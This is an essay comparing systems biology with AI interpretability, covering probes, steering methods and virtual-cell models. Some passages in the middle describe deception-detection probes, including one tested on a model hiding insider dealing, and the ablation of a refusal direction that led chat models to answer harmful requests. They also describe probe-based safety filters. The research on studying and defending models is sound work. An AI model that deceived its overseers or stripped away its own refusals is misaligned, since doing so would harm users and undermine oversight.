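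On December 1, 2026, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues from Google DeepMind and academic partners published a stronger result in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. They start from the baseline, the average response, and train a language model to predict only the difference from it. Across 32 kinds of test, with drugs, genes or cells missing from the training data, CellGemma recovered 49% of the signal achievable given the experimental noise. The average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model of similar scope 31%.

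They then used CellGemma to look for compounds that make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can attack. After screening 15,000 compounds virtually, they chose some candidates that were absent from the training data and tested them in the laboratory. Several raised the amount of GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect differed between cell lines. One would also have to test compounds picked at random or by a simpler method to know how much work the virtual screen saved.

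So by late 2026 a deep model can beat the average response on a broad set of tests, which most could not do a year earlier. Older models still lose to simple baselines. In November, *The Delta Gap* (2026) found that a trivial linear baseline beat every deep model tested on one standard data set. Both the contest's results and CellGemma's own also show that a prediction is still worth less than half as much as the experiment it is supposed to replace.

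### Reading and adding a direction

Interpretability researchers have their own ways of working without the mechanism. The simplest is the linear probe. Researchers collect texts with and without some property, save the vector **h** that a language model computes for each at a certain layer, and fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*)))

is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the others. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, describe the same method as one of the main ways to reuse a neural network trained on proteins or cells, since the probe needs only a small set of labelled examples.

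In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe to detect deception from the activations of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They trained it on simple statements the model made when told to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on quite different cases, such as a simulated trader hiding insider dealing. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still thought it too unreliable to be the only defence. At that setting, if 1 in 10,000 conversations were deceptive, about 100 of every 101 flags would be false alarms.

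Representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues named in 2023, also uses directions to change behaviour. In its simplest form, researchers run a language model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to answer honestly or dishonestly. They subtract the average activations:

**d** = average of **h** for honest prompts − average of **h** for dishonest prompts.

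While the model answers a new prompt, they add a multiple of this direction to the activation at the same layer: **h**′ = **h** + α**d**. For example, if the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then **d** = (2, 0), and with α = 0.5 an activation of (1.5, 4) becomes (2.5, 4). Later layers process the new vector as usual. A larger α has a stronger effect, but the text becomes incoherent if α is too large.

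It is also possible to remove a direction. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found one in each of 13 chat models that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If **u** is this direction scaled to length 1, then

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **u**)**u**

erases it. The models then answered most harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers could control refusal without knowing which components had computed the direction or how later layers used it, much as doctors prescribed ezetimibe before anyone knew its target.

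In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues published a gentler version. They had several open models play hundreds of characters and found that the main difference between the resulting activations was how far each was from the models' usual persona as a helpful assistant. They then corrected the activations only when they drifted too far from it:

**h**′ = **h** + max(0, τ − **h** · **a**)**a**,

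where **a** is the assistant direction with length 1 and τ is the threshold. Since ordinary conversations rarely cross the threshold, the correction leaves most answers alone. It roughly halved the rate of harmful answers to prompts that try to talk a model into another persona, with little loss of ability.

Steering also has a simple baseline, which is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared several methods of making two Gemma models write about a given concept. An instruction in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that edited activations. Steering can still be useful, since a model may ignore an instruction or a hostile user may override it, but a study that recommends steering should report how well a good prompt works.

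### When the sparse autoencoder lost

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of this kind, between probes for detecting harmful intent in what users write. One was a linear probe on a language model's ordinary activations. The others could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team had hoped these would be more reliable because the features should correspond to real concepts.

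The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of attack. A probe using a single autoencoder feature was clearly worse. One using about twenty features did well on texts like those in training, but worse than the ordinary probe on the new attacks. Suspecting that the autoencoder had been trained on too few conversations, the team trained it further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that the team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and takes this as one more sign that mechanistic work in general is not worthwhile. That conclusion is too broad, since the comparison was about detecting a property that the researchers could already name and label. Such labels let researchers fit a direction directly, whereas an autoencoder has to find its features without them.

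In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features on 113 data sets and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes, even with few examples, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text, where they had expected the features to help most. Later that year, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that sparse autoencoders are still useful for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to label. The DeepMind team had itself used them to find faults in its data. For steering, Dana Arad and colleagues found that autoencoder features work two to three times better when researchers select them by their effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate them.

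Simple probes have gone into commercial use. In January 2026 Anthropic researchers described a filter against attempts to extract dangerous information from Claude. It combines linear probes with separate classifiers and sends only suspicious conversations to the classifiers that need the most computation. The filter used one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every conversation, and it wrongly refused about 1 in 2,000 requests. Probes add little computation because they use activations the language model has already computed.

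Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect attempts at cyberattacks. János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that their first probes, trained on short texts, failed on long ones. A probe that averages over all tokens may miss one harmful passage in a long document, and one that looks at each token separately has many more chances to raise a false alarm. The team had to redesign the probes and train them on more varied data. These probes are among the clearest practical successes of interpretability so far, even though they don't explain how the model arrives at its outputs.

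### A few variables, and where they stop working

Some researchers look for the smallest set of variables that predicts what a system will do. Arco Bast and colleagues started with a detailed simulation of a nerve cell in a rat's brain that receives thousands of signals. They grouped the signals in many ways and checked which groupings still predicted when the cell fires. They needed only to add up the signals, weighted by how recent they were and how far from the cell body they arrived, and subtract a penalty if the cell had just fired. This rule predicted the simulated cell's firing with 97% accuracy and, with slightly different weights, worked for seven cells of very different shapes. But it covers only the case where something touches a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat. When a rat moves its whiskers itself, the prediction needs more variables.

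In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that three combined scores captured about 97% of the differences among roughly 100 language models on standard tests. They fitted their formulas to the weaker models and then predicted how the stronger ones would perform, a more demanding check than holding back models at random. Epoch AI, a research institute, has since combined dozens of tests into a single index of ability. Such scores are useful for forecasting, but they could be a poor guide to a model trained in a new way, which might have an unusual mixture of strengths.

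Virtual cells show how much the choice of test matters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, measured the correlation between predicted and real responses in four human cell lines, first for all the perturbations they had held back and then only for those whose responses were unlike any in training:

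| Prediction method | All held-out perturbations | Those unlike any in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average training response | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Linear regression on the deep model's inputs | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Full deep model (with the Tahoe-x1 encoder) | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The deep model looks best in the first column only because the training data include genes similar to most of the held-out ones. For example, turning down one gene for a ribosomal protein has much the same effect as turning down another. To find out why the model fails on the rest, Zhang and colleagues used tools from mechanistic interpretability. By replacing activations, they found that the first attention layer adds almost the same vector to every cell, and that later layers need only 4 to 32 directions of its output. The training perturbations fix these directions, so the model incorrectly predicts any response that requires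 a different one.

They also showed how a biologist can anticipate this failure before doing an experiment. If the predicted response is far from every response in the training data, the prediction is probably poor. The correlation between this distance and the prediction's accuracy was 0.81 in absolute value, compared with 0.88 when the distance was measured from the real response, which is unknown before the experiment. Similarly, a company that monitors a language model with a probe could try sending a conversation to a slower check whenever its activations are unlike those the probe was trained on.

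Building a good test can be as hard as building the model. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, let AI agents work on the 2026 challenge for 34 days. The organisers scored only two entries a day, so the agents judged most of their 4,550 experiments with a local test on other cell lines. At first, the local scores correlated with the official ones at only 0.24, and many apparent improvements meant little. One cause was that the local cells had been measured to a different depth from the official ones. The agents corrected the test whenever it disagreed with the official score, and later versions reached a correlation of up to 0.88. Their final entry scored 0.234 on the three cell lines used for the leaderboard and 0.220 on three new ones, so little of the improvement was specific to the leaderboard lines.

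## Whether systems biology succeeded

Sydney Brenner, one of the founders of molecular biology, wanted to know how molecules produce a cell's behaviour, and better predictions alone would not have satisfied him. In *Sequences and consequences* (2010), he dismissed the biology that filled the journals as "low input, high throughput, no output" and argued that systems biology was bound to fail. Other biologists have judged the field more kindly. The verdicts differ partly because people expect different things of the field, and partly because some are based on arguments of principle and others on citation counts or an attempt to rerun hundreds of published models.

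### The sceptics

Brenner objects that systems biologists try to solve an inverse problem, working backwards from how a cell behaves to how it works. He compares this to X-ray crystallography, in which researchers infer a molecule's structure from the pattern of spots that X-rays make after passing through a crystal. The brightness of a spot gives only the square of the wave's amplitude, so a brightness of 9 could come from an amplitude of 3 or −3. With *n* spots there are 2ⁿ combinations of signs, which for 300 spots is about 10⁹⁰, too many to test. Researchers can get around this by measuring the signs in another way, or by using outside knowledge to rule out most structures, as Watson and Crick did for DNA.

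Brenner thought that biologists could not work out the right model of a cell from observations, though observations could show that a model was wrong. In his view, they had no theory to limit the possible models, and most of their data were inaccurate snapshots of processes that take anything from milliseconds to years.

This is a good argument against collecting data in the hope that a computer program will find the explanation. It is weaker against the galactose study by Ideker's group, who started from a pathway geneticists already knew and used new knockouts to choose between explanations. They were eliminating models, which Brenner considered legitimate.

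He wanted biologists to solve the forward problem instead, by identifying the cell's parts and how they interact, then calculating what the cell does. He thought the cell was the right level because biologists could look from it down to the molecules and up to the organism. A mammalian cell has about 20,000 active genes, but their proteins usually work together in molecular devices. If the average device contains ten proteins, there are about 2,000 devices, and compartments such as the nucleus divide these into groups of roughly 200. Once biologists know how a device responds to its inputs, they can ignore its internal structure. To predict what a drug does to the heart, for example, they would follow its effect from a receptor through a chemical messenger and a release of calcium to the proteins that contract the muscle.

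Brenner called this scheme Cellmap, and much of it is hard to tell apart from systems biology. Its devices resemble the modules that Hartwell's group proposed in 1999, and the simulation of *M. genitalium* was a forward calculation of this kind. The forward problem is also hard. Brenner expected biologists to measure each molecule's properties directly, but a single missing measurement can spoil a prediction, as it could in the growth-factor model.

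In *Systems Biology: How far has it come?*, the enzyme specialist Athel Cornish-Bowden (2011) was nearly as sceptical but gave figures. Only 19 publications had mentioned systems biology before 2000, compared with about 500 in 2005 alone. Yet a database of about 90 mathematical models contained few models of metabolism that used measured enzyme speeds, not many more than had existed ten years earlier. Those few covered cases such as the breakdown of sugar in red blood cells and sucrose production in sugarcane. Usually a single group had measured the enzymes for the model, in conditions close to those in a living cell, and such models could match experiments closely. Most other published measurements were useless for modelling, because biochemists had chosen arbitrary conditions or had not measured the reverse reaction.

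Cornish-Bowden therefore blamed researchers for gathering data without a question in mind, and suspected that some used the name "systems biology" mainly to attract grants. His count is narrow, since it leaves out flux balance analysis, which needs no enzyme speeds. The clearest success he mentions is Denis Noble's model of the heart. Noble began it around 1960, forty years before the systems biology movement started, so it is good evidence for mathematical modelling but not for the movement.

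### Three phases of systems biology

For the twentieth anniversary of the journal *Molecular Systems Biology*, Bheda and colleagues asked contributors to its first issue to look back. The most systematic answer came from Ruedi Aebersold, who helped develop large-scale protein measurement and was a senior editor of the journal for more than a decade. He divides the field's history into three phases.

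In the first, biologists did molecular biology on a larger scale. They measured all of a cell's genes, mRNAs or proteins, and expected to understand the cell once they knew what every part did. The data turned out to be too complicated for that. Mathematical models gave insight into small groups of molecules, but the methods did not scale to larger ones.

In the second phase, biologists drew molecular networks. Their maps reduced an enormous number of possible interactions to those that cells actually use, and some are now among the most widely used resources in molecular biology. Aebersold gives four reasons why they still explained less than biologists had hoped:

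- Biologists draw separate maps for different kinds of interaction, such as protein binding and gene regulation. In a cell, all of these happen at once and affect one another.
- Most maps are static, so they cannot show that two proteins meet only in, say, a dividing cell.
- The maps do not distinguish interactions that depend on each other from interactions that exclude each other. If proteins B and C bind to the same site on A, the map connects A to both, although A can hold only one at a time.
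- Each protein is a fixed dot, but real proteins change. ERK with phosphates attached can do things that ERK without them cannot.

None of these problems comes from errors in the data. A map without a single false line would have them too.

Aebersold thinks a third phase is beginning, in which biologists treat the cell as a complex adaptive system. Such a system consists of many different agents that respond to signals and organise themselves through local interactions, without a central controller, and their combined behaviour is robust. In a cell, the agents are mostly proteins. When a signal arrives, some of them change state and assemble into new structures, which then change what the cell does. Instruments are getting better at measuring the states of proteins as well as their amounts, so Aebersold predicts that the coming decades will be the golden age of systems biology.

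His account of the disappointment is more convincing than his optimism. The description of a complex adaptive system would fit a city as well as a cell, and he derives no prediction from it. Better measurements should help with static maps and fixed dots, but the first phase also brought far better measurements, and they did not produce the explanations biologists expected.

Two other contributors are more cautious. Joel Bader, whose team had used shared genetic interactions to find members of the same pathway, says that biologists still face the main problem of 2005, which is that they know a cell's parts but not how those parts connect. They still cannot reliably predict how proteins interact, and large-scale methods for measuring these interactions have improved much more slowly than DNA sequencing. Lee Bardwell, who studies how cells keep signalling pathways from interfering with each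 other, now thinks that much of the crosstalk between pathways is useful because it combines signals, and that some of the rest is noise the cell can tolerate. Aebersold had written in the journal's first editorial that biologists knew little about how a cell turns many signals into one response, and Bardwell still considers this one of the field's most important questions.

The journal invited these people to celebrate a field in which they had done well, so their admissions of failure are better evidence than their praise.

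### A winter, or an ordinary part of biology

In March 2026, Helmy and Selvarajoo asked whether systems biology was entering a "winter", like the periods when disappointment with AI reduced interest and funding. They point out that the journal *BMC Systems Biology* closed in 2019 and that the impact factors of related journals have fallen, while those of journals about AI in medicine have risen quickly. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations received in one year by the articles it published in the previous two years.

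Helmy and Selvarajoo call this an imperfect measure but a reasonable indicator of interest. A more serious weakness here is that the measure could fall either because the field is shrinking or because it is spreading into other fields' journals. If immunologists publish a mathematical model of an immune pathway in an immunology journal, they are using systems biology, but the article is not counted in that field's own journals. One of the declining journals in the comparison, *PLOS Computational Biology*, also covers much besides systems biology. Counting articles that use such models, wherever they appear, would be more informative.

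Four months later, Alber and colleagues described systems biology as a mature science, intertwined with most or all of biology and even with clinical research. They pointed to its departments and training programmes, and to the rapid growth in publications and US funding awards that contain the phrase "systems biology". These counts measure the popularity of a label, which is what Cornish-Bowden had complained about. Alber and colleagues also found that "data" had become more common in the titles of systems biology articles in their own journal from 2018 to 2024, while "system" seemed to have become rarer. This might mean that biologists now take systems for granted, or that they have gone back to collecting data.

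*From systems to biology* describes systems biology in the early 1990s as a field with strong mathematical traditions that differed drastically from other biological disciplines, so absorption would be a large change. In *The Organism as a System*, the philosopher Daniel Nicholson (2026) doubts that systems biology ever brought a new view of the organism. He thinks systems biologists continued molecular biology with more powerful techniques. In his view, they still study parts and then add the interactions, so they always expect to reach the whole organism later.

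Nicholson wants to revive the ideas of the embryologist Paul Weiss, who used to show his students what blending does to a chick embryo. A blended embryo contains the same molecules as an intact one, so a complete list of them leaves out something essential. This is a good argument against the view that a parts list is enough, but a weaker one against simulations, which can include the positions and interactions that blending destroys.

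Brenner accused radical systems biologists of trying to escape from molecules, while Nicholson thinks the field never moved far enough from them. The galactose study and the whole-cell simulations fit Nicholson's description better, because both explain behaviour in terms of molecules and their interactions. That is a failing only if such explanations are insufficient, and Brenner thought they had to be sufficient.

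### Did biologists leave mechanism behind?

Philosophers have had a version of this dispute too. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the system's behaviour. In *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, Brigandt, Green and O'Malley accept that many mathematical models extend this kind of explanation. For example, a diagram of the molecules in a body clock may show several feedback loops, but it takes equations to find out whether the loops produce a steady rhythm of about 24 hours. However, they argue that systems biologists also do at least three things that are not mechanistic in the usual sense.

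Some researchers mainly want to control a biological system. Lignin, for example, hardens plant cell walls and makes plants more difficult to turn into biofuel. One model of how plants make lignin gave only partial insight into the process because it relied on estimated parameters, but it showed which components researchers could change to reduce the amount of lignin.

Others explain a behaviour by the shape of a network. Their usual example is the tolerance of scale-free networks to random damage, which has held up poorly, as has the power law it depends on. HIV is a better example. Many of the immune system's signals pass through a single type of cell, the CD4+ T cell, so losing these cells does great damage. The network's shape explains why these cells are a weak point, but explaining the disease also requires knowing that the virus attacks them.

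Design principles are the most interesting case. One example is the rule that robust and exact adaptation requires integral feedback, which Yi and colleagues proved for linear systems. The rule applies to any system that adapts this way, but it doesn't describe the proteins of *E. coli* or any other particular mechanism.

Matthiessen's *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology* rejects an earlier version of this argument by the philosopher Pierre-Alain Braillard. In Matthiessen's account, biologists describe a phenomenon, propose possible mechanisms for it, and then test them. Equations and design principles help them propose mechanisms. The result about integral feedback, for instance, rules out many mechanisms for adaptation, but in this account biologists have not explained adaptation until they know which molecules are involved.

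A precise thermostat also uses integral feedback. If the principle alone explained adaptation, it would explain the thermostat and the bacterium in the same way, and a biologist could not use it to predict the effect of changing a particular protein. Matthiessen also finds the explanation circular, because it attributes *E. coli*'s integral feedback to its exact adaptation, and its exact adaptation to integral feedback. The principle also does not explain why *B. subtilis* has three adaptation systems when *E. coli* has one. Removing any two of the three severely impairs *B. subtilis*'s movement.

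Matthiessen is right that a design principle cannot replace a description of the molecules. It also cannot explain how the feedback evolved, and would indeed be circular as an answer to that question. But from the principle we can work out whether a bacterium with completely different proteins would also need integral feedback, which we cannot do from a description of *E. coli*. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to call this an explanation.

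In practice, the mechanism came first, since Yi and colleagues started from Barkai and Leibler's model of particular enzymes. Biologists do without mechanism when they use virtual cells, and largely do without it when they use flux balance analysis, but they use these methods to make predictions. Matthiessen's account fits this predictive work less well, because a researcher who only wants less lignin may never finish working out the mechanism.

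### Four standards of success

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Philosophy of Systems and Synthetic Biology* (2017) characterises the field by its modelling strategies rather than by a subject or a level of organisation, so no single discovery could settle whether it succeeded. We can still ask whether it has produced useful tools and data, accurate predictions, general principles and cures.

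Systems biology has done best on tools and data. Besides the maps and databases, biologists now have a common format for mathematical models, SBML, which about 280 programs support. This is close to the standard language that Lazebnik complained biologists lacked. But the models are less reliable than one would expect.

Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, tried to reproduce 455 published models made of ordinary differential equations, which describe how quickly each quantity changes. They entered each article's equations and numbers into different software from the original, and counted a model as reproducible if it produced at least one of the article's main graphs.

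| Result | Number of models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as published | 233 | 51% |
| Worked after the team corrected likely errors | 40 | 9% |
| Worked with help from the original authors | 13 | 3% |
| Did not work | 169 | 37% |

Typical errors were a plus sign in place of a minus, a misplaced decimal point, or a missing starting concentration. The team tried to contact the people who built 90 models, and only 27 replied. The sample was not random, and Tiwari and colleagues think it overestimated reproducibility because they were less likely to select models that seemed irreproducible at first sight.

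This is some of the strongest evidence in the debate because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the field. The test was lenient, however. *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* describes a further check, whether separate simulation programs give the same results, but a model can pass both checks and still be wrong about the cell.

Predictions have been most successful for small systems. Gomez-Cabrero and Tegnér (2017), in *Iterative Systems Biology for Medicine*, compared the field's progress with the research agenda Kitano set out in 2002. They give the examples of the cell-division cycle and the nerve impulse, which researchers could simplify because both were confined and well enough understood physically. Uncertainty about structure and parameters makes larger systems much harder to predict.

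*What's next for computational systems biology?* (Voit, Shah and colleagues, 2023) lists several successes. Eric Davidson's group worked out the regulatory networks that control how an embryo forms its body plan, and Denise Kirschner modelled tuberculosis. Gregory Stephanopoulos's group used models to bring a bacterium's production of an amino acid close to the theoretical limit. The paper also lists a simulator of insulin treatment that the US drug regulator has approved as a substitute for some dosing studies. The simulator is the most persuasive example because the researchers had to convince somebody outside the field. However, the list has the same weakness as the counts of drug discoveries, since we do not know how many similar projects failed.

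A model can also make good predictions while being wrong about the parts. James Locke and Andrew Millar recall in the anniversary collection that their early model of a plant's daily clock assigned several functions to a few components. Researchers later found more components working in parallel and had to revise those assignments. In the same collection, Edison Liu says that in 2005 he saw the ultimate goal as predicting a biological process from a list of its components. Twenty years later he thinks biologists are only beginning to approach that goal, and the virtual-cell results of late 2026 support his view.

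Systems biology has found only a few general principles, of which integral feedback is the best example. Another is end-product inhibition, in which the final product of a pathway slows an early step, so the cell makes less when it already has enough. Voit and colleagues report that theorists have proved this to be the best form of control under most realistic conditions, and it is common in nature. The power law and the bi-fan have held up much less well, though Voit and colleagues still present the bi-fan as a typical network motif.

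Voit and colleagues admit that biologists are far from having a theory comparable to those of physics. Engineers could use Jupiter's gravity to speed up Voyager without testing the manoeuvre first, because they trusted the laws of motion. Voit and colleagues suggest evolution and the genetic code as the closest biological equivalents, but both were known before systems biology began. They do not know whether future laws of biology would be exact or only probabilistic, or even whether today's mathematics is suitable for them.

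Systems biology has fallen furthest short in curing disease. Helmy and Selvarajoo write that breakthroughs in curing diseases such as cancer and diabetes remain elusive. In 2017, Gomez-Cabrero and Tegnér found that dynamic models and causal analysis had made little impression on doctors, and they blamed a gap between associations and causes. Suppose 50 genes are unusually active in patients with a disease. Some may cause the disease while others merely respond to it, and a drug that blocks a gene that merely responds may do nothing. Systems biologists had become good at finding the 50 genes, but not at telling which ones to block. Gomez-Cabrero and Tegnér expected faster computers, richer data and better algorithms to close this gap. Nine years later, Helmy and Selvarajoo are still calling for AI predictions to be combined with mechanistic models.

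The lack of cures is weaker evidence against systems biology than it seems, because medicine is slow even when the cause of a disease is clear. Biologists discovered in 1982 that mutations in Ras can drive human tumours, but the first drug to block a mutant Ras reached patients only in 2021. Credit is also hard to assign. Voit and colleagues report that many drug companies now have in-house teams that simulate diseases and treatments. If such a team helps to choose a better dose, patients may benefit without anyone crediting systems biology.

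## How far neural networks resemble cells

The history of systems biology can guide interpretability researchers only if neural networks and cells are hard to understand for similar reasons. Sceptics and optimists about interpretability both appeal to biology. Sceptics say biologists study complex systems at a high level, and optimists reply that cells once seemed just as hopeless to understand, but biologists broke them down into their parts anyway.

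### The case against starting with the parts

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the sceptical case in AI Frontiers in May 2025. They describe neural networks as complex systems, in which countless weak connections between components produce behaviour that a few components alone would not show. Meteorologists do not track every molecule of air, and psychologists do not add up each neuron's contribution to a thought. People often cannot explain their own choices. A driver choosing between two similar parking spaces may be responding to dozens of small influences without noticing any of them.

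Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind has to leave things out. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times shorter. If so short a description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something much smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the explanation to lose the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the dangers lie.

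Their last argument is the field's record:

- From 2015, researchers generated images that strongly activate a single neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to detect whiskers or similar things, but many responded to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision. One kind hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the classifier with random numbers.
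- In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT. With a different collection of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
- In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, uses for one task. Their explanation worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should start from higher-level properties, as in representation engineering, and spend less on mechanisms.

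Biology is a poor example for those who want to study high-level properties without mechanisms. Biologists began with visible traits, such as the colours of peas, then studied the genes and proteins behind them, and they kept those mechanisms when they turned to whole systems. Exact adaptation in *E. coli* is a high-level property, but its explanation depends on which receptors a single enzyme acts on. Even weather forecasters, who ignore molecules, have for decades calculated how small parcels of air push and heat one another, which is a mechanism on a larger scale.

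The argument from length applies only to an explanation of everything a model does. The genome of *E. coli* has more than four million letters, yet one short equation explains how the bacterium's tumbling rate recovers, though not everything else the bacterium does. Similarly, a paragraph couldn't contain all the facts a language model has memorised, but it might explain how the model looks one up.

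Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about edge cases, but edge cases are at least as serious a problem for the approach they prefer. A direction that represents honesty is an average over many prompts, so it is an even shorter summary than a circuit. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay that recommends looking for simple laws, made this objection. If a one-sentence rhyme can make a model ignore its safeguards, the commenter wrote, an account that averages millions of parameters into a single variable will miss the event developers need to prevent.

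The record is embarrassing, but it is a reason to test methods early. Researchers found the fault in saliency maps by running a control with random weights, which they could have done at the start. Hendrycks and Hiscott also do not hold representation engineering to the same standard, though an ordinary instruction in the prompt has since proved better at steering models.

### The case for patience

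Chris Olah, an early interpretability researcher, collected parallels with biology in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). Olah compares interpretability researchers to early anatomists, who described what they found in their first dissections without knowing how it was organised. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, much as some genes have several unrelated effects. Separately trained networks often develop the same features, just as dolphins and bats evolved echolocation separately. Olah notes that this last parallel is loose, because echolocation is an ability while a feature is an internal part, so a closer match would be a chemical that evolved twice.

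Recurring patterns have been the most useful parallel in practice. An image classifier may contain many copies of one circuit, each for a different orientation, and Olah reports that recognising this can make a description up to 50 times simpler. But biologists' standard methods for finding such patterns assume that most parts are unconnected, while nearly all neurons in neighbouring layers of a neural network are connected. Olah asks readers to take all the analogies with "a big grain of salt".

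*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect structure that people can understand. Evolution and training both work under constraints, although neither rewards a system for being understandable. A cell has limited energy and space and has to build its machinery from proteins. A neural network has a limited number of weights and can run only the algorithms its architecture allows. These constraints may repeatedly lead to the same solutions, which researchers can learn to recognise. The paper adds that cells must have seemed incomprehensible to the first molecular biologists, who responded by founding new sciences.

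This comparison leaves out the research programmes that looked hopeless and failed, since few people remember them. Biologists also had far more time. Barkai and Leibler could still work on explaining *E. coli* a century after its discovery. Gurnee and colleagues think fully understanding neural networks is possible but would take about as much effort as understanding living things has taken.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts expects interpreting neural networks to be easier than biology, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. That argument is only partly right, because nobody designed the mechanisms that training produced.

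Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that researchers should study complex AI systems in the same way as organisms, and give an example of the benefits. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if it had a label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Researchers examining CLIP's internal activity found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and suggests others like it. A tester might have thought to try the label without knowing about these neurons, but finding them gave researchers a reason to try it.

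In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bets that within five to ten years interpretability researchers will have an "MRI for AI" that can reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. But he also thinks that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these estimates, the MRI would arrive three to nine years after such AI. Amodei suggests that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years and that they could use part of it for interpretability, but even the whole lead would not close a three-year gap. He argues that interpretability is still useful before it is complete, since each advance helps researchers find more problems.

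### Laws, mechanisms and levels

Physicists instead look for simple laws that describe complex systems. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. *Interpretability through two lenses* criticizes interpretability researchers for adding to the complexity of neural networks by attaching further networks to them and extracting millions of features. The essay expresses hope for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

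Simon and colleagues made the fullest case for such laws in April 2026, under the name "learning mechanics". Some of their evidence is already useful to engineers, who can find the best learning rate on a small network and use it on a much wider one if they scale the network's settings in the right way. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. Other evidence suggests that different networks learn similar things. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of vision models. But Simon and colleagues cite recent work showing that this convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

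Simon and colleagues want to predict averages and expect their theory to fail in many special cases. They also say it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. A law of this kind might predict how many errors the next model will make but not whether that model will help somebody build a weapon. The commenter on the other essay adds that a variable is valuable only if developers can steer it easily and predictably, and averages like temperature may not qualify. The essayist replies that the second law was meant to illustrate a general guide, like the rule that perpetual motion is impossible. Biologists already have one such rule in integral feedback.

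Researchers do not have to choose a single level of explanation. Simon and colleagues compare their own work to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that no single level is the mechanistic one. For example, one brain scientist can treat a nerve cell's firing as a single step in a larger mechanism, while another explains the same firing by channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Williams and colleagues therefore reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism, since a feature that involves hundreds of neurons is already a higher-level part.

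Williams and colleagues also question the search for one true way to divide a network. A larger sparse autoencoder often splits a feature into several narrower ones, which many researchers take as a sign that they have not yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues think that the broad and the narrow divisions may both be legitimate, and that the better one depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

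This removes one worry, but divisions still need testing, because two divisions of a network can predict different results for the same ablation, and random features can score as well as trained ones. Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention. They also recommend studying behaviour more carefully, including how a model fails on unusual inputs, because these failures can reveal which algorithm it uses.

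### Does training produce modules?

Research at any of these levels would be easier if neural networks consisted of nearly separate parts. In *Book Review*, the researcher John Wentworth recalls a biologist who evolved an electronic circuit on a computer and asked an engineer to work out what it did. The engineer refused because nobody had designed it for people to understand. Wentworth used to think that understanding cells and understanding neural networks were equally hopeless, but he changed his mind after reading a textbook by Uri Alon, who argues that evolution repeatedly produces the same small set of understandable circuits.

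To measure how modular a network is, researchers can divide it into groups and calculate

*Q* = Σ [*l*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)²],

where the sum runs over the groups. *L* is the number of connections in the whole network, *l* is the number inside the group, and *d* is the number of connection ends attached to the group's members. The second term is roughly what one would expect if the connections were random. For two triangles joined by a single connection, *L* = 7, and each triangle has *l* = 3 and *d* = 7. This gives *Q* = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Treating everything as one group gives *Q* = 0.

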